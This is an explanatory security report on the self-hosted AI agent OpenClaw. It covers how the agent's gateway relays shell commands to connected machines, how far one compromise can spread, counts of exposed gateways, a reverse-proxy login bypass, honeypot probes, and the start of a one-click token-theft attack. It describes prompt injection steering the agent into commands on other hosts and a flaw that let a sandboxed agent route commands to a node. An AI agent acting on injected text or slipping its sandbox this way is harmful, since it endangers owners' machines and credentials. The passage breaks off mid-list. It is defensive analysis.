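# Remote Nodes and Control Planes as Attack Surfaces in Self-Hosted AI Agents

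## How a self-hosted agent runs commands on other machines

A self-hosted AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks and runs on its owner's computer or rented server. It can edit files, run shell commands and act through the owner's accounts. An outside provider usually hosts the model, while the agent's software, settings and stored credentials stay on the owner's machine.

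OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent of this kind that people message through chat apps such as Telegram or WhatsApp. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published it as Warelay in November 2025, and it was also called Clawdbot and Moltbot before it became OpenClaw on 30 January 2026. The non-profit OpenClaw Foundation now looks after the project and released version 2.0 on 30 August 2026.

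An OpenClaw installation is built around one process, the gateway, which receives messages, runs the agent and routes its tool calls. In the smallest installation, the gateway and everything it interacts with are on one computer. Many owners connect other machines, called nodes, so that the agent can run commands on them. They also administer the system remotely through its control plane, the interfaces that control the agent, its settings, its credentials and its connected machines. An operator is a person or program that has authenticated to administer the gateway.

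Both extensions enlarge the attack surface, which is every point where an attacker can send input to a system. They also enlarge the blast radius, the set of machines, accounts and data an attacker can reach from one compromised point.

### What a node is for

OpenClaw's *Nodes* defines a node as a companion device that connects to the gateway and offers it commands. A node may be a Mac, an iPhone, an Apple Watch, an Android phone or a headless machine, which runs the node software without a graphical interface. A node's command surface is the list of commands that it offers and the gateway has approved. This might include camera and location commands on a phone, while on a server it is mostly the shell. Nodes do not run their own gateway, and chat messages go to the gateway, never to a node.

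OpenClaw's developers suggest using headless nodes on build servers, lab machines and network storage, and as a lightweight place to run automated jobs. They also suggest them for owners who confine the agent's commands on the gateway to a sandbox (an isolated environment) but want to delegate some approved commands to another host. Some of the agent's skills (folders of instructions for particular tasks) depend on programs that exist only on macOS. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, connecting a Mac can make those skills available to a gateway that runs on another operating system.

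The node software can run in a terminal window or as a background service under the user's account, started by launchd on macOS, systemd on Linux or Task Scheduler on Windows. It reconnects automatically when the gateway restarts. A node host also gives the agent access to the machine's browser unless the owner turns this off, so a computer added to compile software may also expose its browser profile to the agent.

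### The path of one command

Suppose an owner has connected a build server under the name "Build Node" and writes from a phone to ask whether last night's build finished. The request then takes this path:

1. The chat service delivers the message to the gateway machine. The gateway adds it to the conversation and passes the conversation to the model, along with descriptions of the tools the agent may use.
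2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request for the gateway to do something. For shell commands the tool is `exec`. In OpenClaw's *Exec tool* the only required field is the command itself; the model can add a working directory, environment variables and a time limit, which is otherwise 30 minutes. Two more fields concern the place of execution: `host`, which takes the values `auto`, `sandbox`, `gateway` or `node`, and `node`, which takes the name of a particular machine. Nothing has run yet.
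3. The gateway works out where the command should go. With `host` and the configured default both left at `auto`, it uses the sandbox if one is active and its own machine if not. It never picks a node by itself. A node comes into play when the tool call asks for `host=node` or when the owner has made nodes the default, and while a sandbox is active the gateway rejects a request to leave `auto` for a node.
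4. The gateway selects the node. Under the rules in OpenClaw's *Run commands on a node*, it takes the machine that the call or the configuration names. If neither names one and exactly one paired, connected node can run shell commands, the gateway uses that one; if there are several, someone has to choose. When the chosen node is offline, the gateway refuses the call and does not redirect it to another machine.
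5. The gateway reads the node's execution policy and prepares a plan for the run. It then sends the command over the node's connection. The gateway's method for relaying commands to nodes is `node.invoke`, and the command it carries here is `system.run`, with the command line, the working directory and the time limit as its parameters.
6. The node machine checks the request against its own exec approvals, the rules or human confirmations that apply before a shell command runs, and starts the command. It ignores any attempt in the request to change `PATH`, the list of folders in which the system looks for programs. It also strips a long list of variables that could make an interpreter load extra code at startup.
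7. The node sends back the command's normal output, its error output and its exit code in a `node.invoke.result` message. The gateway hands these to the model together with the identity of the node, and the model either writes the owner a reply or makes another tool call.

The model produces text and never connects to the build server. The gateway turns some of that text into commands on other machines. An attacker can therefore reach a node either by taking over the gateway or by influencing what the model writes. Prompt injection attempts the second by placing text in what the model reads to make it follow the attacker's instructions. A command that results from an injected web page goes through the same seven steps as one the owner asked for.

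The permissions that apply in step 6 are those of the account running the node software on the node machine, not those of the gateway's account. Even if the gateway runs under an account with few permissions on a rented server, its commands can delete the owner's documents on a laptop when the laptop's node host runs under the owner's everyday login. Turning off the agent's file-editing tools does not prevent this, because `exec` can still write and delete files wherever the chosen machine's file system allows it.

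When the OpenClaw menu bar app serves as the node on a Mac, the node service forwards `system.run` to the app, which checks the approvals and runs the command in the user's graphical session. A headless node host on a Mac runs the command itself by default.

Shell commands can reach a node only by this route. Operators can send other commands straight to a node with `nodes invoke` in OpenClaw's command-line program, but that command rejects `system.run`. OpenClaw's *Exec tool* specifies that remote execution is synchronous. The gateway waits for the node's result and cannot leave a managed background process running on the node, although it can on its own machine.

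### Connections, roles and scopes

OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes a single protocol for connecting to the gateway, which operators use for administration and nodes use for their own traffic. It runs over WebSocket, which keeps a connection open so either side can send a message at any time. The node opens the connection, by default to port 18789 on the gateway, and the gateway sends commands back over it, so the node machine needs no open port of its own. The Apple Watch is an exception because watchOS blocks this kind of networking for ordinary apps. A watch that connects directly instead polls the gateway with signed HTTPS requests on the same port.

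In local mode, the default, the gateway listens only on loopback, the network address a computer uses to connect to itself. Other machines normally cannot reach that address, so a node running on one of them cannot connect. OpenClaw's *Run a node host* describes an SSH tunnel as one solution. The node machine opens an encrypted login connection to the gateway machine and sends the node traffic through it, so the gateway can stay on loopback. Other owners put the gateway behind a web proxy or use Tailscale, a service that joins a person's devices into a private network. Whichever they choose, adding the first remote node requires them to open a route into a process that was previously closed to the network.

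A connection begins with a handshake. The gateway sends a random value, and the client signs it with a key that identifies the device. The client's reply also includes a credential and the role and permissions it requests. The gateway answers with the role and permissions it grants. A new device normally has to go through pairing first, in which the gateway accepts the device and gives it a lasting credential.

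The two ordinary roles are `operator` and `node`. The command-line program, the browser-based Control UI and automation scripts connect as operators. Machines that offer commands connect as nodes. A node requests no operator permissions and instead sends a list of its commands. According to OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol handshake*, the gateway treats this list as claims to check against its own list of allowed commands. Cloud machines that host agent sessions connect under a separate role, `worker`, which uses a closed protocol of five message types and has no access to the general operator methods.

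An operator connection also carries operator scopes, which are named permissions that limit what it may do. OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* contains ten of them. These five matter most for control of other machines:

| Scope | What it allows |
|---|---|
| `operator.read` | Viewing status, lists, logs and conversations |
| `operator.write` | Sending messages, invoking tools and relaying commands to nodes; includes `operator.read` |
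| `operator.pairing` | Listing, approving, rejecting and removing devices and nodes |
| `operator.approvals` | Handling requests for approval of shell commands and plugin actions |
| `operator.admin` | Changing the configuration, installing updates and giving high-risk approvals; satisfies every operator scope |

The other five scopes cover narrower access to conversations, interactive questions and voice sessions. An older list in the handshake documentation has eight scopes and lacks the two that limit a person to reading conversations or running their own.

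A client with `operator.write` can relay ordinary commands to nodes directly. It needs `operator.admin` to relay a few sensitive ones, such as browser control and directory listing, or to start a session with its shell bound to a chosen node. But with `operator.write` alone, it can still message the agent and ask it to run something. OpenClaw's developers accept this, noting that operators "can already run agents with exec on this device". Withholding `operator.admin` therefore does not keep a client away from a node's shell. Only the execution policy on the agent and on the node can do that.

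Scopes also depend on how a client logs in. A gateway can have one shared token or password, and OpenClaw's developers treat anyone who presents it as a trusted operator. A client that logs in this way receives the full default set of scopes on several of the gateway's HTTP interfaces, even if it asks for fewer. Teams can instead give each verified user a role that limits their scopes, and require some users' sessions to run in a sandbox.

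### The trust model and the default setting

A trust boundary is a line across which requests must be checked because the party making them is not fully trusted. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* places one around each gateway. The developers expect each gateway to serve a single operator or a team whose members trust one another. They do not support sharing a gateway among people who might attack each other, and they tell such users to run separate gateways, ideally under separate operating-system accounts or on separate machines. The trust model treats operator scopes and team roles as guardrails among colleagues. If an agent has tools, everyone who can message it shares its authority to use them, and anyone who can edit the gateway's configuration files counts as a trusted operator.

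The gateway and its nodes share a boundary and form one operator domain, in which the gateway sets policy and the nodes execute commands. Once a node is paired, the gateway's actions on it count as the operator's own. The developers describe the gateway's use of `system.run` on a Mac as remote code execution, the term for an attacker's ability to run programs of their choice on someone else's machine. Here the ability is part of the product's design, but anyone who gains control of the gateway also gains it.

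This model determines what the project accepts as a vulnerability. The developers close reports of prompt injection without action unless the attack also gets past a policy, an authentication check or a sandbox. If a malicious email gets the agent to delete files on a connected server, they don't count it as a vulnerability if the settings allowed the agent to delete those files. The developers expect such attacks, and they advise deciding first who may talk to the agent, then where it may act, and assuming that the language model can be manipulated.

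There is a reasonable case for drawing the line this way. A personal assistant that runs shell commands for its owner needs the owner's authority, and a permission system inside one such process could not reliably separate hostile users. The weak point is that one owner's machines can differ greatly in value. If someone connects a hobby server and a work laptop to the same gateway, a problem on the server could spread to the laptop, even though both belong to the same trusted person. The developers recommend separate gateways for strong separation between machines, as they do for separation between people.

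Two settings determine how much the agent can do inside the boundary without human review. `security` can be `deny`, which blocks shell commands, `allowlist`, which permits only listed ones, or `full`, which permits them without checking them against a list. `ask` determines whether a person is prompted never (`off`), when a command is missing from the list (`on-miss`), or every time (`always`). OpenClaw's *Exec approvals*, as of 25 November 2026, gives the defaults for both gateway and node hosts as `full` and `off`. Sandboxing is also off by default. Under these defaults, once an owner has paired a node and approved its shell commands, a command the model issues for that node runs without anyone seeing it first.

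OpenClaw's developers describe this default as "intentional UX, not a vulnerability by itself". An owner can set a stricter policy on the gateway, the node, or both. The node keeps its own copy of the policy, and if that copy is stricter than the gateway's, it applies to commands sent to that node. The developers advise anyone who finds the default too broad to change it before enrolling the node, because their quickest enrolment method, a single-use setup link from an administrator, approves the node's shell commands along with the device.

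## How far one compromise can spread

A node gives the gateway a shell on another machine, which often holds credentials for further systems. Drawing the installation as a directed graph helps show how far an attacker can get from a given starting point. Each point in the graph is an asset (a machine, an account or a service), and an arrow, or edge, from X to Y means that control of X gives control of Y. The blast radius of X is X itself and everything an attacker can reach from it by following edges. Graph theory also uses "node" for a point, but here a node is always a machine connected to the gateway.

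*SoK* (2025), a survey of authorization in agent systems, describes the same measure for permission graphs. Finding the edges is the hard part in practice, because the agent's settings do not list all of them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) counts everything an agent can effectively use: credentials, file permissions, network routes, tool endpoints, delegated tokens and services that will act on its behalf. It defines the blast radius as ending where the attacker would need a new authorization decision. OpenClaw's default settings require no such decision between the gateway and a node's approved shell, so the gateway has an edge to every node with an approved shell.

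### Six assets, with and without nodes

In this invented example, a gateway G has three nodes: a laptop L, a build server B and a storage server S. The laptop holds a key to a production host P, and the build server holds a token for a package registry R. The storage server holds no credentials for other systems. The edges therefore run from G to L, B and S, from L to P, and from B to R.

The table shows how many assets an attacker can reach after compromising any one of the four machines. The last column includes the effect of a flaw that lets any node take control of the gateway.

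| Machine taken | No nodes paired | Nodes paired | Nodes paired, with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway G | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Laptop L | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Build server B | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Storage server S | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Average | 1.5 | 2.75 | 6 |

Pairing the nodes changes only the gateway's row. An attacker who breaks into the laptop still gets the laptop and the production host, but one who breaks into the gateway now gets all six assets. This makes the loss from a gateway breach six times as large, and no other machine gives an attacker access to all six.

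The flaw adds return edges from the nodes to the gateway. An attacker on the storage server can now take over the gateway and from there reach the laptop and the production host. Machines that can all reach one another have the same blast radius, so even the least valuable machine in the group is as useful to an attacker as the gateway.

Suppose attackers have a 2% chance each year of breaking into each of the four machines, independently of the others, and never attack P or R directly. Without nodes, they could reach all six assets only by breaking into all four machines in the same year, a chance of about 1 in 6 million. With nodes and one-way edges, they need to break into the gateway, so the chance is 2%. With return edges, breaking into any one of the four machines is enough, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 7.8%.

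That 7.8% is also the chance that attackers break into at least one of the four machines. This chance is the same in all three arrangements, but the flaw turns every break-in into a total loss.

Return edges also make adding a machine riskier. The storage server connects only to the gateway. With one-way edges, adding it puts one more asset in the gateway's blast radius but doesn't change the chance of losing everything. With return edges, it raises that chance from 5.9% to 7.8%. For an installation with ten nodes, the chance would be about 20% a year, compared with 2% if the edges ran only outward. Pairing a neglected lab machine because it holds nothing of value is therefore safe only if the machine cannot act on the gateway, and actual flaws have let nodes do so.

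The "no nodes" column is accurate only if the gateway has no other way into these machines, which is not always true. By default, OpenClaw automatically approves a new node when the gateway can already log in to that machine over SSH and confirm the node's key there. In that case, an attacker who controlled the gateway's account could have reached the machine over SSH before it was paired, though pairing gives the agent a more convenient route.

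### Why a sandbox on the gateway does not contain a node

When an owner turns on OpenClaw's sandbox, the agent's tools run by default in a Docker container. According to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, the container has no network access, a read-only root filesystem and no view of the agent's workspace. These restrictions limit what a command written by the model can do to the gateway machine. The gateway process runs outside the container, so an attacker who takes it over still gets all its connections to the nodes.

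The gateway container's restrictions don't apply to commands that the gateway sends elsewhere. On an unsandboxed node, such a command runs with all the permissions of the node host's account.

The `auto` setting keeps a sandboxed model from choosing to run commands on a node on its own. But an owner can configure a node as the destination, and according to OpenClaw's *Exec tool*, commands then run there even when a sandbox is active, except in sessions that require sandboxing. An owner can also permit elevated mode, which runs shell commands outside the sandbox on the configured host. If that host is a node, the commands run outside both the container and the gateway machine.

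To show the effect in the graph, the sandboxed agent needs its own point, A, separate from the gateway process G. A working sandbox gives A no outgoing edges, so an attacker who controls the model's output through prompt injection can't reach any of the six assets. If the owner sends the agent's commands to the build server, A gains an edge to B, and the attacker can reach B and R. If the nodes also have return edges, the attacker can go from B to G and then to everything else, without breaking out of the container.

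For a short period, a sandboxed agent could use this route to send commands to a remote node without the owner configuring it. NVD's *CVE-2026-42434 Detail* (2026), an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, covers the affected OpenClaw versions, from 2026.4.5 up to but not including 2026.4.10. The agent could put `host=node` in its tool call, and the gateway would run the command on the node. GCVE's *GHSA-736R-JWJ6-4W23* (2026), a copy of the project's 17 April 2026 advisory, describes the fix, which makes routing follow the active sandbox policy.

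The security company VulnCheck rated the flaw 8.7 out of 10. It recorded a high impact on the vulnerable system and none on any other system, although the flaw's whole effect is to move a command to another machine. This makes sense if the gateway and its nodes count as one system, as they do in OpenClaw's trust model. But the score is then the same whether an owner has one spare node or twenty, so it doesn't show how far a compromise could spread.

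### When an edge is uncertain

The model treats control as all or nothing, but many real edges work only under some conditions. The gateway cannot send a command to an offline laptop, though an attacker with persistent access to the gateway can wait for the laptop to reconnect. When an exec approval requires human confirmation, the edge works only if the human confirms. Some return edges are narrow by design. OpenClaw's *The trust boundary* describes cloud workers that may call only a fixed list of gateway methods, with credentials that last ten minutes.

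*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) reports that 8 of 12 attempts at lateral movement (spreading from one machine to others) succeeded in tests of QClaw, an OpenClaw variant. The successful techniques included planting scheduled jobs on a remote machine and forwarding ports over SSH. Twelve test cases cannot establish how likely an attack is to cross any particular connection between machines, but they show that an attacker who has a route to another machine sometimes fails to use it.

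One remedy is to assign a probability to each edge. If the production key on the laptop has a passphrase that attackers obtain half the time, an attacker on the gateway reaches 5.5 assets on average instead of 6. Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) build a measure for company networks on this idea in *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*. They give each network service a "pivot potential", the chance that access to it lets an attacker move on. In their examples, a remote desktop connection gets 0.9 and a database port 0.2. They multiply these values along each route, then calculate the chance that at least one route succeeds, which for two routes is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). Their blast-radius estimate is the average share of the network that an attacker reaches across all possible starting assets.

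The idea is sound, but the formulas have two defects that matter here. They treat the first step of any attack as certain, so the passphrase would affect the result for an attack that starts on the gateway but not for one that starts on the laptop. They also add the same route again at each round of the calculation. With the passphrase in place, the calculated chance of getting from the gateway to the production host is 0.5 after two steps, 0.75 after three and 0.875 after four, although the only route has not changed. If the calculation runs long enough, the chance of compromise for every reachable asset approaches certainty and the weights no longer matter. The evidence is also thin, consisting of small constructed networks and a qualitative observation from one company's network. Both authors work for ColorTokens, which sells software for dividing up networks.

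A simple graph cannot represent a step that needs two things at once. Suppose the laptop's key works only through a private network whose password is on the build server. An attacker then needs both machines to reach the production host. The laptop's own blast radius falls to one, but the gateway still reaches all six assets because it controls both machines.

Attack graphs can represent such combinations. *Thinking in Graphs* (2026) traces their development from a formulation by Phillips and Swiler, through automatic generation by Sheyner and colleagues, to MulVAL, a tool that derives attacks from logical rules. The conclusion of a MulVAL rule follows only when all its preconditions hold. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL with facts about AI agents, such as which agent receives outside input, which tools it has and which other agents it passes data to. The researchers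 applied it to a trip planner and an automatic email responder, and generated multi-step attacks that ended in data theft or in misleading the user. *ATAG* models cooperating agents inside an application, so an owner analysing a gateway would have to add facts about paired machines and the credentials on them.

### Shared causes and unequal losses

The 7.8% figure depends on the four break-ins being independent. They may not be, since one owner may use the same password on several machines, or the same flawed software may run on all of them. If a single cause compromises either all four machines or none, the chance of losing everything is 2%. Return edges don't change that, and neither does pairing the machines at all, because the attacker gets into every machine directly. Nodes add the most risk when the machines were well separated before. If the break-ins never coincided, the chance with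 return edges would be 8%, so the true value lies between 2% and 8%.

In *Optimizing Credential Blast Radius Through Trust Boundaries and Delegation*, Taipale and Lainio (2026) study services that issue credentials to one another, and weight each service by the damage its loss would cause. Their simpler score multiplies the probability of each possible compromise by the total weight of the services it can reach, then adds up the results. This counts a service twice when two compromises both reach it. Their exact score instead uses, for each service, the probability that at least one compromise reaches it, and allows for any dependence between compromises. The simpler score is never lower than the exact one, and the two are close when the probabilities are small.

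In the invented example, with every asset given a weight of 1, the exact expected loss is 0.12 assets a year without nodes and 0.218 with them. The simple score gives 0.12 and 0.22. Taipale and Lainio's main model does not cover return edges because it requires a tree in which each service has exactly one parent. The calculation still works if it counts all the machines that can reach each asset. The expected loss is then 0.466 assets a year, or 0.48 by the simple score.

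Weights matter because a count treats a spare disk and a production server alike. If the production host has a weight of 10 and the other five assets have 1 each, the whole installation is worth 15. Compromising the laptop alone then exposes assets worth 11 without any flaw, although the count ranked it level with the build server. Adding return edges raises the storage server's total from 1 to 15. The weights and probabilities are the owner's judgement, and Taipale and Lainio take both as inputs. They leave out software supply-chain attacks and movement between machines that does not use credentials. A flaw that lets a node run code on the gateway would need its own edge.

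### How the published measures compare

*MemSentry* (2026), a framework for detecting malicious changes to an agent's memory, has the measure closest to the plain reachable set. Its "attack radius" is the share of a system's components that a change affects directly or through dependencies. The search for affected components stops at a fixed depth, so it can miss losses. With return edges, an attacker needs three steps to get from the storage server through the gateway and the laptop to the production host. A search limited to two steps would find four of the six assets and miss the two outside systems.

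The table applies the measures to the invented example, with every edge certain and no depth limit.

| Measure | No nodes | Nodes paired | With the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing all six assets in a year | about 1 in 6 million | 2% | 7.8% |
| Tyagi and Murugesan: average share reached, from all six starting assets | 22% | 36% | 72% |
| Taipale and Lainio: exact expected loss in a year | 0.12 assets | 0.218 assets | 0.466 assets, with the extension to return edges |
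| MemSentry: share reached from the storage server | 17% | 17% | 100% |

Tyagi and Murugesan's estimate rises from 22% to 36% when the owner pairs the nodes, but because it is an average, it doesn't show that the whole increase comes from the gateway. A figure for one starting point can also be misleading, since the storage server's stays the same after pairing. An owner deciding whether to add a node needs to know both the reach of each machine and the chance of a total loss, because pairing and return edges affect these two measures differently.

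Other papers use "blast radius" differently. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) defines it as the largest distance between any two actions available to an agent, which measures how varied the agent's powers are, not how many assets it can reach. *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?* (2026) uses the term for an estimate of how much traffic a proposed repair might disrupt among nearby services. This estimate covers accidental disruption but not what an attacker could do next with the credentials on those services.

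*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) proves that blast radius cannot grow as one agent delegates work to another, provided each delegate gets at most the permissions of the agent above it and a damage budget that can only shrink. Muruaga tested an implementation on 99 delegation scenarios, with chains two to eight steps long. In a reachability graph the same property holds automatically, because if X has an edge to Y, then X can reach everything that Y can. It holds even with return edges, which make the laptop's blast radius equal to the gateway's but no larger. In Muruaga's design, the narrowing of permissions at each step is what protects the later agents, and the proof assumes that no attacker can compromise the infrastructure that enforces this narrowing. OpenClaw's gateway does much of that enforcement, so the guarantee would not cover an attacker who has taken the gateway.

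## How attackers reach the gateway

Some owners put the gateway on the public internet, where anyone can try to connect. Others put it behind a web proxy, and until late January 2026 the gateway treated traffic from the proxy as local and let it in. Attackers can also go through the owner's browser, because a web page open there can connect to a gateway that no outside machine can reach.

### How a private service becomes public

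Most exposed gateways are probably exposed because of something their owners did, often without foreseeing the result. OpenClaw's documentation, Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* and Luz's *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (2026) all say that the gateway listens on loopback by default, although SecurityScorecard's *Beyond the Hype* claims that a fresh installation listens on every network interface.

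During setup, the user chooses where the gateway should listen. Cruz, in *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*, an analysis for the security company Bitsight, lists the main options as loopback, "LAN" (every network interface) and Tailscale. On a home network, a router usually keeps outsiders away from a gateway in LAN mode. A rented cloud server has its own public address, so LAN mode opens the gateway to the internet. Cruz found that cloud servers were the most common choice, partly because online influencers recommend them to people who want to use their assistant from anywhere.

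Those owners get an error when they open the Control UI over plain HTTP from another machine. The UI identifies a browser by a device key, which browsers allow only over an encrypted connection or on the local machine. The error message recommends HTTPS or local access, but it also mentions a setting, `allowInsecureAuth`, that removes the device check and pairing for the Control UI. Cruz saw owners either turn this setting on or put a proxy in front of the gateway. With the setting on, the gateway still required a token or password, but it accepted the single letter "a" as either.

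Containers can expose a gateway with less warning. Each container has its own loopback interface, so a gateway inside one must listen on another interface before the host can reach it. If the owner then publishes the port, Docker opens it on all of the host's addresses by default. To keep the port private, the owner must specify the host's loopback address in the port setting.

### Counting exposed gateways

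The first counts came from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. According to AI CERTs, the researchers Luis Catacora and Jamieson O'Reilly searched it on 25 January 2026 and found about 1,009 pages labelled "Clawdbot Control". The company Knostic found about 1,862 a day later, and SOCRadar counted 900. *Hundreds of Exposed Clawdbot Gateways Leave API Keys and Private Chats Vulnerable*, an alert from the University of Hong Kong, also reports over 900. Bitsight's general internet scans found a number of the same order of magnitude, almost 1,000 instances between 1 and 27 January.

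Later counts used several methods. Censys, which scans the internet and sells access to the results, searched for the titles of the control pages. The security company Hunt.io did the same in *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures* (2026). SecurityScorecard's research team, STRIKE, matched the Control UI's browser-tab icon. Bitsight scanned the default port every day and added up the distinct instances.

Two figures from March rest on Censys data. One is in CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), which publishes its query, a search for machines that Censys labels as running OpenClaw. Etay Maor of the network security company Cato Networks gave the other in a VentureBeat interview, which Nextcoreenews (2026) reproduces and Claw Times summarises.

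| Date in 2026 | Count | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| Late January | over 900 | HKU; SOCRadar's count of 900, as AI CERTs reports it, is similar |
| 31 January | 21,639 | Censys, page titles |
| 3 February | 17,470 | *Hunting OpenClaw Exposures*, page titles |
| 27 January to 8 February | over 30,000 | Cruz, running total from daily scans of port 18789 |
| Early February | 40,214 | SecurityScorecard, browser-tab icon |
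| February | 135,000 | SecurityScorecard's figure, as CyberDesserts reports it |
| 24 March | about 500,000 | Maor's live check, as Nextcoreenews reports it |
| 31 March | 63,070 | CyberDesserts, Censys software label on four ports |

SecurityScorecard runs a live dashboard that updates every 15 minutes. Penligent cites press reports that put the dashboard's count at 135,000 and later at more than 220,000. SecurityScorecard's written report does not include the 135,000 figure.

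Some of the increase was real, since Censys saw the total climb from around 1,000 to over 21,000 in less than a week. But a change in method can also look like growth. SecurityScorecard describes a rise from 24,034 to 40,214 within 24 hours, though the first count came from searching page titles and the second from matching icons. Only 23,505 of the 40,214 showed an active control panel, which is close to the first count.

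The project's name changes also affected the results. Censys searched for the titles "Moltbot Control" and "clawdbot Control" on 31 January, a day after the project became OpenClaw, so its search would have missed panels with the new title. Bitsight's running total is biased upward because it includes gateways that somebody tried for a day and then shut down. Results from Shodan alone also vary widely. CyberDesserts reports that a Shodan search for machines that identify themselves as running the software finds only a fraction of the Censys total, while Cyera's *The OpenClaw Security Saga* counted 24,478 servers through Shodan.

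The two March figures differ by a factor of eight, although they are only a week apart. CyberDesserts counted only machines that Censys had scanned within about a day and that answered on one of four ports. A broader search could also find gateways on ordinary web ports, behind proxies or in older scan records. CyberDesserts concludes that exposure fell by about 53% after February, but that estimate compares SecurityScorecard's peak with a Censys query, and Maor's figure does not fit the decline. *OpenClaw Security Exposure Watchboard*, by fanweixiao, describes an undated watchboard that lists 605,904 instances, more than half of them in China. The published counts show rapid growth in January and early February but do not establish a trend after that.

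### Visible, unauthenticated and exploitable

A scanner that recognises a page title or an icon shows that a gateway is visible, but not that a stranger can log in. Censys could load the page on most of the instances it found, but these required a token before showing anything useful. In its alert, the University of Hong Kong describes its 900 instances as unauthenticated, whereas Xcitium's *ClawdBot Security Flaw Exposes 900+ AI Gateways Worldwide* says only that many of them lacked authentication.

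HackingPassion reports that O'Reilly, of the security company Dvuln, looked more closely and found more than 1,800 exposed panels, of which eight were completely open and 47 had working authentication. The rest fell somewhere in between, so the results do not give a reliable share of open gateways. The total is therefore a poor estimate of how many an attacker could enter without authenticating.

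SecurityScorecard also tried to count exploitable gateways and flagged 15,200 as vulnerable to remote code execution, or 35.4% of the 42,900 network addresses it had found. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* puts the share at 63%, citing the same research. SecurityScorecard also reported 53,300 exposed instances with links to earlier breaches, which is more than the number of addresses it found, so the figures cannot all describe the same set of machines.

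The three flaws that SecurityScorecard lists also require more than a reachable port. CVE-2026-25253 requires the owner to open a link or web page, another flaw requires a maliciously named project path in the Mac app, and the third helps code already running in a container to escape. The 15,200 figure is therefore better evidence of outdated software than of gateways that a stranger could take over just by connecting. Outdated software was still a serious problem, because versions from before late January also had weaknesses in the login.

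A drop in the number of visible gateways is ambiguous because, as CyberDesserts points out, closing port 18789 removes a machine from the count without changing what the agent may do or what else is on the machine. Most machines in its sample also had SSH open, and thousands ran database services.

### How a proxy made outsiders look local

A reverse proxy is a web server that accepts outside connections and forwards them to another service, often on the same machine. Owners use programs such as nginx or Caddy for this, usually to add encryption or a domain name. The gateway receives the connection from the proxy, not from the original visitor, so if both run on one machine, the connection comes from loopback.

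Clawdbot, as the project was then called, used the address of the incoming connection to decide whether a client was local. *Caught in the Wild* (Fogel and Cohen, 2026) shows from the source code that the gateway classified every visitor who came through a proxy as local, and trusted them automatically, unless the owner had listed that proxy as trusted. If no token or password was configured, the gateway also required neither by default. An owner could therefore keep the gateway on loopback, as the documentation advised, and still give anyone on the internet access through the proxy.

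O'Reilly reported the problem, and the project fixed it on 26 January 2026. Clawdbot's *fix(gateway): prevent auth bypass when behind unconfigured reverse proxy (#1795)* makes the gateway check for two headers, `X-Forwarded-For` and `X-Real-IP`, which proxies usually use to pass on the visitor's address. If either header arrives from a proxy that the owner has not listed as trusted, the gateway no longer treats the connection as local. If authentication is also off, it rejects the connection. The developers also made a token or password compulsory that day.

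The header check misses any proxy that adds neither header, since the proxy still looks like a local program. Nginx adds the headers only when configured to. Mandatory authentication closes much of this gap because visitors who look local now need a credential too. The remaining danger is any other check that the gateway relaxes for local connections.

The same assumption turned up elsewhere in OpenClaw within weeks. GitLab's *CVE-2026-29613* (2026), an advisory first published on 17 February, covers the handler for messages from BlueBubbles, a program that relays Apple's iMessage. The handler treated any request from loopback as authenticated. If OpenClaw ran behind a proxy, an outsider could therefore skip the password and insert messages as if they had come through the chat service. The repair to the gateway's main login had not fixed the mistake in other parts of the program that checked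 separately whether requests were local.

### What attackers tried on a decoy gateway

Fogel and Cohen of Pillar Security also put a honeypot online, a decoy that records what visitors attempt. It imitated a Clawdbot gateway on port 18789, and the first probes arrived within minutes. Their report of 29 January 2026 describes visitors who sent prompt injections to the agent, and others who ignored the agent and used the gateway's own protocol.

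In one recorded session, a visitor first checked whether the gateway was running and which devices were present, then requested the agents, conversations, configuration, available models, installed skills and scheduled jobs. At the time, the configuration reply contained the owner's API keys and chat credentials in plain text. Other visitors requested an old protocol version, apparently hoping to find a release that did not yet check device identity. Some claimed to be the Control UI and requested administrator scopes.

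Requests for the list of connected nodes made up 16% of all traffic, which Fogel and Cohen interpret as interest in spreading to other machines. However, all the traffic came from only seven network addresses, and the report gives percentages but no totals. One address sent 67% of the traffic and also made the heavy node requests, so the 16% may largely reflect a single scanner's checklist.

The attempts to run shell commands are harder to interpret. Fogel and Cohen argue that the attackers had read the source code, because the methods they probed match real gateway functions. But the shell commands arrived in a format the gateway does not support. The researchers suspect that these visitors were trying to exploit a flaw in an unrelated program, gemini-mcp-tool, and had added Clawdbot's file paths to an existing scanning kit. The decoy shows that attackers had found the gateway's port and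 that some knew its protocol, but not how many real gateways they entered.

Probing continued in the spring, although the numbers depend heavily on what each sensor counts. SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 requests that mentioned OpenClaw or other AI products on a honeypot between 10 March and 13 April. CyberDesserts cites data from GreyNoise, which monitors internet scanning, showing that 9,993 addresses probed port 18789 on 31 March. GreyNoise classified 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs also use this port, so not all of the probes were aimed at OpenClaw.

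### A web page that steals the token

Putting the gateway back on loopback stops these scanners, but the owner's browser can still reach it. The browser's same-origin policy normally prevents a page on one site from reading data on another, but it does not block WebSocket connections, which the gateway uses. The browser attaches an `Origin` header naming the site that opened the connection, and the server has to read this header and refuse sites it doesn't recognise.

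depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026) describes an attack that combined a missing `Origin` check with a flaw in the Control UI. depthfirst, a security company, found the Control UI flaw with an automated code scanner, and one of its researchers built the full attack. It worked as follows:

1. The owner opened a malicious web page. The page opened the owner's Control UI in a background window, through a link that included the address of the attacker's server as the gateway to use.
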